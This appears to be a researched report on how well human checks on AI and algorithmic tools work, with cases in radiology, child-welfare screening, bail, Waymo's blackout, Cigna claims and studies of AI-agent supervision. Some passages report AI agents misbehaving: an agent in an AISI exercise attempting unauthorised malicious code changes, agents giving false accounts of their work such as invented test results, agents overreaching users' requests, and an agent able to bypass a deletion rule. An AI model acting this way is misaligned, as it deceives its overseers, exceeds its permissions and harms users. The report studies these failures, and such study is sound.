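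The rejection rate cannot distinguish between them, as an invented example shows. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans a year and 10 of the flags are wrong. In the first year, radiologists reject 30 flags, including all 10 wrong ones. In a later year they reject 12, a rate of 12 per cent. If those 12 include all 10 wrong flags, the radiologists have learned to accept more of the correct flags while still rejecting every wrong one. If the 12 include only four wrong flags, six patients may get blood thinners they don't need.

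Radiologists kept finding clots at a steady rate on scans the AI had cleared, which is some evidence against a general loss of vigilance. But they could have stayed alert for missed clots while becoming too ready to accept flags. Some sites also started using the AI a year or more after the first ones, and the developer improved the interface during the study, so part of the fall may have had nothing to do with how any one radiologist behaved.

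Follow-up scans offer only a limited answer, because 1,375 of 35,896 patients (3.8 per cent) had another scan within 30 days. The published percentages imply that the radiologist had rejected the AI's flag for 26 of them. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot in eight of these 26 patients, and neither found one in 17. In another 48 patients, the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found. On the second scan, neither found a clot in 26 of these 48 patients, and only the radiologist found one in 15.

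The 26 vanished clots may have been real, because treatment can dissolve a clot. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found one on the first scan, both found one again in only 36.1 per cent of follow-up scans. A clot on the second scan may also have formed since the first. Follow-up scans can show that some rejected flags deserved another look, but we cannot use them to estimate what share of rejections were mistakes, especially as doctors choose which patients to scan again.

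Death rates don't settle the question either. Deaths within a year of the first scan were almost the same before and after the AI arrived, at 11.7 and 11.8 per cent, while deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3 to 5.1 per cent. But the share of scans from emergency departments also rose, from 56 to 75 per cent, so the two groups of patients were not alike. Experts could get much closer to an answer by reviewing a sample of the flags that radiologists accepted in each year.

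Radiologists also differed greatly in how often they rejected the AI's flags. In the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected none, while the 5 per cent who disagreed most rejected around half or more. Some of this spread is chance. A radiologist who read 5.4 scans a month, the median during the AI period, would see only about seven flags a year. If they tended to reject 12 per cent of flags, they would still have a 41 per cent chance of rejecting none of the seven.

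Some of the spread may reflect different ways of working. The software recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the picture of a suspected clot. Radiologists who did this for about 8 per cent of flags rejected 19 per cent of flags, as did those who did it for about 45 per cent. Those in between, at about 26 per cent, rejected only 9 per cent. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who viewed the fewest pictures bypassed the AI, while those who viewed the most examined its evidence and found reasons to disagree. If so, two radiologists could have the same override rate even though only one checked the AI's work.

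### A software fault in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-maltreatment hotline decide which calls need an investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, using predictions of whether a child will be placed in care or be the subject of another call. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had calculated scores as if parts of a family's history did not exist.

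De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault as a natural experiment, since they could not ethically have shown workers wrong scores on purpose. They recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score the worker had seen. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, leaving 11,802 cases from before and after the tool was introduced.

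When the predicted risk of placement in care was high enough, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. Workers still declined 34 per cent of all cases with this label, and 43 per cent of those where the label was a mistake.

Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30 per cent of the rest. Cases that should have had the mandatory label were investigated about equally often whatever score the worker saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Investigators' findings support these decisions. Within the same band of displayed scores, the county offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with an underestimated score, compared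 with 15 per cent of the others.

Workers who ignored the score would have produced much the same pattern, because the families with underestimated scores did have more worrying records. But the workers were paying some attention to it, since the share of cases they investigated stayed at around 45 per cent after the tool was introduced, while the share investigated among cases that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58 to 71 per cent. They seem to have used the score as one piece of evidence and given it less weight when the rest of the case conflicted with it.

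Besides the score, the workers had what they heard on the call and the family's records in the county's system, which still held the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before there was a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well, since they might never practise reading the raw records, a concern Bainbridge also had about operators.

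This was a favourable kind of edge case for a human check because the tool lacked a fact that the worker could find in a familiar place. An error in the county's records would have misled both the tool and the worker. The workers also seem to have corrected individual cases without recognising that the tool was faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have spotted the fault if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score, but also warn that workers might then have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records.

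The study does not measure harmful overrides. A worker who declined a correctly labelled case may have made a mistake, or may have known that someone had visited the family the week before. The benchmark is the tool's own corrected score, which estimates risk better than the faulty score but can still be wrong about a particular child.

### Bail and the missing outcomes

Bail judges' overrides have a much worse record. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A tool scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain.

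The selective labels problem from the Dane County trial arises here too, because nobody can observe how the people a judge jailed would have behaved if released. Comparing only the people who were released is misleading, since the judges chose them. The two extreme assumptions, that every detained person would have behaved well or that every one would have behaved badly, show only that between 0 and 98 per cent of judges did worse than the tool.

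Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using the fact that the court assigns people arrested at about the same time to judges almost at random, so the judges see similar mixes of defendants. The records of judges who release nearly everyone therefore show roughly how all defendants would behave if released, including those a stricter judge would have jailed.

The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, which they call the misconduct rate. They then extended the trend to estimate that the misconduct rate would be 14.7 per cent if judges released everybody. They made the same estimate for defendants below various risk scores. It was 13.8 per cent for those the tool recommended releasing, who made up a little over 80 per cent of the total.

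They could then compare each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants with a rule that releases the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. This separates skill from leniency, because a judge who ranked defendants' risk as the tool did would match it exactly, even if the judge wanted to release more people than the tool's designers did.

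About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, the rate of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the tool had chosen the same number of people to release. An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than if they had picked people at random. Judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those committed misconduct. If the estimate of 14.7 per cent for all defendants is right, the people the judges jailed would have had a misconduct rate of about 9 per cent if released.

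The comparison with chance is less certain than the comparison with the tool. The 69 per cent has a standard error of 14 percentage points, and the estimate of 14.7 per cent has a standard error of one point, so the people in jail may not have been lower-risk than those released. The finding that most judges did worse than the tool held up in many checks. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so that a violent crime counted for more than a missed court date, the share of judges who did worse was 91 per cent. When they analysed groups separately by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge, the share was never below 74 per cent.

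This result can be consistent with the trial in Dane County, where the judge made better decisions than the tool would have made alone, because the two studies make different comparisons. The Dane County tool did worse largely because it was harsher than the judge. Angelova and colleagues remove any difference in harshness and test only who is better at ranking defendants by risk.

Values matter less here than in many decisions, because these judges could legally consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge who released a high-risk defendant so that the defendant could care for a dying parent would look unskilled in this study. Many people might approve of the release, but it would be an error under the court's rules.

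### What the better judges did differently

About 10 per cent of the judges did better than the tool. Luck does not explain all the differences between judges, since those who did better in the first half of their cases also tended to do better in the second. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to rank them reliably, so Angelova and colleagues compared a group of judges likely to have done worse than the tool with a group more likely to have beaten it.

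The more skilled and less skilled judges overrode the tool at similar rates, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict skill. Police work was the only background that did, and judges who had done it were less likely to be in the more skilled group.

To find the source of the difference, the researchers trained a separate model to imitate each group's decisions, using only the information available to the tool. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the tool. The skilled judges did better than their model, so whatever they added from outside the tool's data was useful. The other judges did worse than their model, which means they would have made better decisions by applying their usual habits consistently and using only the tool's data.

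Both groups had the same written report on each defendant, which included facts that the tool did not use. Less skilled judges were much less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was a strong sign of risk. They gave too little weight to warnings from the court's pretrial officers about things such as a threat to a victim, even though these warnings predicted misconduct.

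Less skilled judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, their release rate for other defendants was about 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. Skilled judges' release rates hardly changed.

The researchers also surveyed the judges about what they considered when setting cash bail. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the more skilled judges stressed factors such as drug problems and whether the person could afford bail, while the less skilled judges gave more importance to demographic factors, including race. The more skilled judges also more often attached conditions such as drug treatment to a release, while the others more often set cash bail. These are correlations, and the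 conditions may have changed how some defendants behaved, so some judges could appear better at predicting risk partly because they reduced it.

### What separates helpful overrides from harmful ones

The success rates of radiologists, hotline workers and judges are not directly comparable. At Northwell, other radiologists decided who was right, and they may miss some of the same things as their colleagues. The judges were measured against what defendants later did, which is a harsher test. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnosis, where the answer already exists and someone could in principle find it, from predicting behaviour, where anyone will often be wrong. A judge can have good reasons for an override, and the defendant may still miss court.

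Having information that the AI lacks is not enough to make an override helpful. The less skilled judges had such information and used it badly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's framework helps to explain why. It separates what a judge knows beyond the tool's data into relevant facts, such as signs of remorse, and noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's tiredness. A judge who looks beyond the score gets both and has to tell them apart.

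Helpful overrides seem to rest on specific evidence about the case that bears directly on the question. Examples are a clot visible in a small artery and a family history that the tool has recorded as zero, both of which resemble Professor Glotz's broken leg. An out-of-state address or a shocking case from the day before does little to predict whether this defendant will come to court, though it may feel equally important to the judge.

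The way people work affects how likely they are to find such evidence. Hotline workers heard the caller and could search the records. The bail judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant or the lawyers. The hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judges typically asked the defendant no questions. They could legally override the tool but had little chance to discover a fact that would justify doing so.

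It may also be easier to correct an AI that has missed something than one that has raised a false alarm. In Allegheny County, workers responded strongly to scores that were too low, but noticed scores that were too high mainly in the top band. A frightening detail in a call can show that a low score is wrong, but workers can't conclude from a calm call that a family is safe. This isn't a general rule, though. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of mistaken sentencing recommendations in Maryland, where judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh and, for violent offences, were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient.

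People may also consider how an override could hurt them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail cases in which only some judges' decisions came with a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright thinks the recommendation changed the consequences of certain decisions for judges. For example, a judge who releases someone on a tool's advice might expect less blame if that person commits a crime. If so, some people who follow an AI's recommendation may privately disagree with it, and records of overrides will understate how often reviewers think the AI is wrong.

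How often someone overrides the AI is a poor guide to how well they do it. Skilled and unskilled judges had similar override rates, as did the radiologists who looked at the AI's evidence least and most. The rate is informative in some settings. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who overrode a hiring test more often ended up with worse hires, but an employer could learn this only by tracking the people hired.

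Reviewers need the same kind of follow-up to improve. A radiologist whose hospital adjudicates disagreements can find out which overrides were wrong. A bail judge gets much less feedback, partly because a defendant who is arrested again usually comes before a different judge. And no one can follow Meehl's advice and count how often a judge is right to override a recommendation to release, because no one sees what the defendant would have done if released.

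## Incidents in which the human check was put to the test

Incident reports are often the only evidence of how a human check performs in events too rare to test in a trial. They can show how a check fails but not how often, because nobody counts the days when the check worked or when it failed and no one noticed. The people who write them often have something at stake, such as a company's reputation or the outcome of a lawsuit.

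### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, were on the roads at the time. Waymo employs staff who respond remotely to queries its cars send in unusual situations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

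Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car sends a person a request to confirm its choice before it goes. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and says they worked well in smaller outages.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday, so the software could usually handle this edge case. But the cars sent so many requests for confirmation in a short time that the staff fell behind. Cars stood at dark intersections and in traffic lanes, which added to the jams. The surge also slowed Waymo's answers on its hotline for police and firefighters, so callers trying to report a blocked road had to wait.

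The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo had only about 2,500 cars across five metropolitan areas, so the figure may count some cars more than once. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car in person. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to park and brought them back to its depots in waves.

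### Edge cases that arrive together

An invented example shows how a well-staffed check can collapse like this. A company has 1,000 cars, and on an ordinary day each sends a request for help once every ten hours, or about 100 requests an hour in total. Each request takes a minute to answer, so three people can handle 180 an hour. If the requests are independent, nearly every hour will bring between 70 and 130, and the staff will never be overwhelmed.

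When the power fails, each moving car reaches a dark signal every five minutes and requests confirmation at one in ten of them, or 1.2 times an hour. The fleet initially sends 1,200 requests an hour to people who can answer 180. Cars stop while they wait, so half the fleet is stuck within about 45 minutes. The queue grows until the cars still moving send only 180 requests an hour.

| Situation | Requests per moving car per hour | Requests staff can answer per hour | Cars stuck in the end |
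|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.1 | 180 | Almost none |
| Blackout | 1.2 | 180 | 850 |
| Blackout, twice the staff | 1.2 | 360 | 700 |
| Blackout, cars ask a tenth as often | 0.12 | 180 | Almost none |

Staffing that assumes edge cases arise independently can leave too few reviewers when one event causes many at once. The company could not have seen this risk in its records, because three people had been more than enough on every earlier day. An average would not show it either, since a system that refers 1 per cent of its cases to people might refer one in a hundred every day, or none for 99 days and then every case on the hundredth. Reviewers get tired in Turan's model of limited capacity, but the check can break down this way even when they aren't tired.

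The same thing could happen to any system that refers cases to people when its confidence is low. If a hospital replaced its scanners, for example, software trained on images from the old ones might suddenly refer most patients to a radiologist.

The blackout also showed that approval gates assume the system can safely wait. An email assistant can wait all night for its user's approval, unlike a car in the middle of an intersection. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that what the car does while it waits should affect how regulators and engineers classify it. On the industry's scale of driving automation, a level 4 car can reach a safe state without human help. A car that simply pauses in a moving lane, in a way a human driver would not, is arguably only at level 3, according to Smith.

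Smith also suggests that poor handling of the queue could have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would explain. Some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent. Smith was speculating, and also raised the possibilities that the blackout cut off communications or that the cars rejected the advice they received. Waymo's account supports the idea of a backlog but does not show how well the company managed it.

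### Waymo's changes and the hearing

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests its cars sent to staff. It began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". In the invented example, reducing requests works far better than doubling the staff. But it also removes the human check from the kind of case the check was introduced for. Whether that is safe depends on how often a person's answer differed from what the car would have done anyway, which Waymo's account doesn't include. If staff nearly always agreed with the car, the requests were causing delay and adding little safety.

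The remedy also applies only to power cuts. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University quoted by Insurance Journal, thinks regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, which could also damage roads and phone networks. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Both say companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

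At a hearing on 2 March 2026, San Francisco officials told Waymo that its communication with emergency services had been unacceptably slow, taking almost an hour in one case. They also said removing stranded cars was not the city's job. Waymo apologised and agreed that it had relied too much on first responders. It said it had adjusted its driving software, given its hotline staff more training and created a system for prioritising urgent problems.

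Waymo's representatives would not tell the city's supervisors how many cars each remote operator handled, how long stalled cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have more capacity. Without the number of cars per operator, nobody outside the company can work out how large a surge its staff could handle. A triage system should get an ambulance moving sooner, but it doesn't shorten the queue for everyone else.

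### Allegations about Cigna's doctors

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna routinely refused requests for payment after spending almost no time on them. According to internal company documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

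The doctors were using a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It is much simpler than most of the AI discussed so far, because it relies on a list of tests and treatments and the conditions Cigna will pay to have them used for. The system automatically approves claims that match the list and sends the rest to a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, who signs the refusals. In many states, an insurer's doctor must review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

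A company might want such a system because checking claims is expensive. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a refusal in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal, which is less than a full review of each claim could have cost.

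In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their case, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its medical directors approved a refusal only after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. The company says PxDx speeds up payment for covered treatment. According to OPB, an Oregon broadcaster, it also argues that automation gives its doctors more time for complex cases. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

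Even if Cigna's description is accurate, a doctor who only repeated the system's comparison of the procedure with the diagnosis code could catch a matching error, but not a fact that appeared only in the patient's medical record. More time per claim would have helped little unless the doctor also opened the record.

Such a doctor could miss evidence in a patient's medical record that justifies a test. Nick van Terheyden, himself a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay because the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no previously documented deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his medical record and found that the test had been justified, and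 Cigna eventually paid.

Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal. ProPublica reported that the chair of a congressional committee, in a letter to Cigna, cited figures from the company's Medicare Advantage plans, which mainly cover older people. About one in five refusals in those plans led to an appeal, and about 80 per cent of the appeals succeeded. These figures concern requests made before treatment, so they may not apply to PxDx. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal. But if 5 per cent of PxDx refusals led to an appeal and the same success rate held, Cigna would learn that 4 per cent of its refusals were wrong and nothing about the 95 per cent that nobody challenged.

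Another doctor's account suggests why a reviewer might not slow down. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director who reviewed files prepared by nurses. Day found files with the wrong name, body part or disease. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation, and Day's correction prevented an almost certain refusal. Day said her bosses didn't want to hear about such mistakes and told her to work faster. Her reviews were slower than PxDx, but her account shows how a speed target can penalise the reviewer who catches the most errors.

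### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that its doctors rubber-stamped the system's refusals. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). He let three of the six named patients continue with a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to run their health plans in members' interests. Two of those three could also continue with a claim under California's unfair competition law.

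Courthouse News reported that Drozd thought letting the system decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button" would conflict with the plan's plain language. This suggests that a signature alone may not satisfy a promise of medical review. But at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did.

The other three patients had believed that PxDx processed their bills. Cigna gave evidence that it had not, and the patients had no evidence to the contrary, so they could not pursue the claims about PxDx. Patients can rarely see how an insurer reached a decision, so complaints are an unreliable way to count a system's errors.

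The court has set the trial for November 2027. One more patient left the case in August 2026, according to the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), leaving two. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed later that month, both sides said that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. These could show how long doctors spent on each claim and how often they disagreed with PxDx, which would be much better evidence than either side's description. The two sides also proposed that the patients ask on 29 October to represent everyone affected, with written arguments lasting until March 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

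### A reviewer who said no

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project used by the public, but a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the project's code, refused the change. The agent was taking part in a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that nobody had authorised the agent to attempt the change. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and confirmed this in an October follow-up (AISI, 2026).

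The maintainer worked under favourable conditions. New code stays out of the project until someone accepts it, and taking an extra day to decide usually does little harm. The maintainer also had the authority to refuse the change and could inspect it directly. Waymo's staff did not have that time, and if the allegations against Cigna are true, its doctors did not look at the patient's file.

AISI's own supervision of the agents worked less well. Its staff were only on the loop, not in it as the maintainer was. The agents took unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July, and AISI noticed only on the 28th, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff then contained the incident within about an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, and it has since improved its monitoring and security.

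AISI warns against taking too much comfort from the refusal, saying that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". One success is also little evidence of how often maintainers catch such changes. If they caught 90 per cent, and ten agents each tried once, there would be about a 65 per cent chance that at least one change got through. A change that a maintainer wrongly accepted might also go unnoticed for a long time.

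AISI reports that it ran the exercise 122 times and that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the runs. But it had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the usual safeguards, and it says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The figures also don't measure how often human reviewers would stop such actions.

### The strike on a school in Minab

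The role of AI, and of the people checking it, is still disputed in the deadliest of these incidents. In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

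The human check would have failed for a different reason under each explanation. If the intelligence was out of date, even a careful reviewer might have approved the strike, because the reviewer and the software would have had the same wrong information. If officers ignored warnings, someone had noticed the problem but could not stop the strike. If the cause was over-reliance on AI, that would be automation bias, and more time to review each target would help most in this case.

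The pace of the strikes doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing the school. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but several teams could have worked at once, and people could have reviewed some targets long before the war.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Even if a human made the final decision, that person may have had no way of finding out that the building was a school.

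### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to people in that position. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator can take the blame for an accident and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it, despite having had little control over what happened.

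Elish's examples in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a misleading control-room light led the operators to think that an open valve was closed. On flight 447, the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude with little practice, much the position Bainbridge had described, and they lost control of the aircraft. In both cases, the operators made real errors, but the design of the system had made those errors more likely.

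An approval gate makes it easy to shift blame in this way, because it attaches one person's name to each decision. Cigna's refusal letters carried a medical director's signature, so a patient would naturally blame that doctor rather than the list behind the refusal. In San Francisco, by contrast, no single worker had approved anything that went wrong, and officials criticized Waymo. In Minab, an inquiry that stopped at the person who approved the target could miss faults in the intelligence or in how the military handled warnings.

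People can also use the idea to excuse too much. A reviewer who had the evidence, time and authority to stop an error, but didn't look, deserves some of the blame. To judge whether a reviewer had a real chance to stop the error, investigators need to know what was on the reviewer's screen, how many cases were waiting, and what would have happened if the reviewer had refused or not answered.

How blame is assigned also affects what an organisation fixes. If investigators conclude that the cause was human error, the organisation usually retrains or replaces the person, and the next reviewer gets the same screen and the same queue. The organisation may then record the incident as one person's lapse, which makes it harder for anyone studying the records later to recognise a design fault.

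## Studies of people supervising AI agents

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking many steps on its own, such as searching files, running commands and sending messages. A coding agent fixing one bug may take hundreds of steps before it reports back. Its supervisor can review the plan beforehand, individual actions as they come up, or the finished work. A supervisor asked to approve a single command may not know what it is for. If they see only the finished program, they may never learn that the agent deleted a folder along the way.

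For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, 12 of them from Microsoft, the researchers' employer. The developers set limits before a task, worked out plans with the agent and reviewed the results, but rarely watched the agent while it worked. The researchers suspect this was because the developers gave agents small, quick tasks, which left little to watch.

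Much of what a supervisor sees comes from the agent itself, including its plan, its stated reasoning and its closing summary. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents mishandling files on people's computers. Among the reports of harm that showed how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 per cent and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11 per cent. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. An agent that misunderstands a task can repeat the misunderstanding in both its code and its summary, so a supervisor who reads both may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. The radiologists who treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own made a similar mistake.

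### Permission prompts

The usual check on an agent's actions is the permission prompt, an approval gate for one action at a time. The software that runs the agent compares each proposed action with a set of rules, then carries it out, blocks it or asks the user. Some systems ask about nearly everything. Others let users set rules in advance, such as allowing the agent to read a project's files but requiring approval for deletions. In a third design, another AI model approves actions it judges low-risk and refers the rest to the user, which is a form of deferral. Users can also turn the prompts off, a setting often called "YOLO mode".

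A prompt usually shows the command the agent proposes to run, not what the command will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. Rules that match particular commands have the same weakness. If a rule blocks the standard command for deleting a file, an agent can delete the file with a line of Python instead.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Just under half said they read the agent's requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them and a fifth said they approved by default. About three-quarters said they read requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since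 people were describing their own habits. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent to work faster.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93 per cent approval rate for prompts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They link this rate to approval fatigue, but careful users of a reliable agent would also approve most of its requests.

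Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports are better evidence of what goes wrong. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action (a few reports involved both). Most of these users therefore never saw a prompt they could have misjudged. Zhong and colleagues say people turn prompts off because there are so many. One person disabled the protection against deletion so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

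Like other incident reports, these cannot show how often agents do damage. They also do not show that a prompt would have prevented the damage. Mistakes by the AI model contributed to the incidents in 168 of the reports, and failures in the software around it contributed in 218.

### When users write their own rules

If too many permission prompts are the problem, choosing them better should help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three designs in a study of 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

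One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model had already allowed eight actions and left the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, for people to decide. A third group set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and looking at private information.

| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when shown (per cent) | All overreach carried out (per cent) |
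|---|---|---|---|
| User decides every action | 18.0 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| AI model chooses what to refer | 10.0 | 46.1 | 46.1 |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 66.8 | 60.4 |

The 66.8 per cent approval rate is not directly comparable with the others, because people with their own rules were prompted only where they had chosen "ask". Anyone opposed to a kind of action could already have blocked it with "never", and the figure leaves out those refusals. The last column counts every overreaching action, whether a person or a rule decided it, and the group with their own rules still did worst. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between this group and the group that decided every action was statistically significant. Yan later added some people to the rule-writing group without random assignment, but the results were similar when they were excluded.

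The rules protected people poorly because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Every action involving private information was overreach, so a "never" rule for it would have blocked nothing useful, but only 10 of 35 people chose one. Participants did not know in advance which actions the rule would cover, so keeping the choice open was understandable. The experiment cannot show why they then approved so many overreaching actions. People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

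The whole session took about 11 minutes, so long-term fatigue doesn't explain these results. People in the second group saw only ten prompts, seven of them for overreach, and still approved nearly half of the overreach.

Some of these approvals were not really mistakes. Calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as overreach, but at least 84 per cent of people in each group approved it, and many travellers would welcome the call. A stricter test counts only approvals of actions that people had earlier said an assistant should never take. Rule-writers approved such actions in 24 of the 56 cases that reached a prompt.

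The group that decided every action blocked about 60 per cent of the overreach and 6 per cent of the required actions. If both kinds of mistake mattered equally, asking people to decide every action would, at those rates, reduce errors only when more than about 9 per cent of an agent's actions were overreach. For an agent that overreached once in a hundred actions, asking every time would add more mistakes than it removed. Asking could still be worthwhile if overreach did much more harm than a needless refusal.

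### Checking finished work

Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues more about reviewing finished work than about any other kind of oversight the study asked about, and they had found ways to review faster. They treated code that passed its tests as correct, and the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. They skimmed summaries for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent when it used a programming language or library they didn't know. Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything an agent produces.

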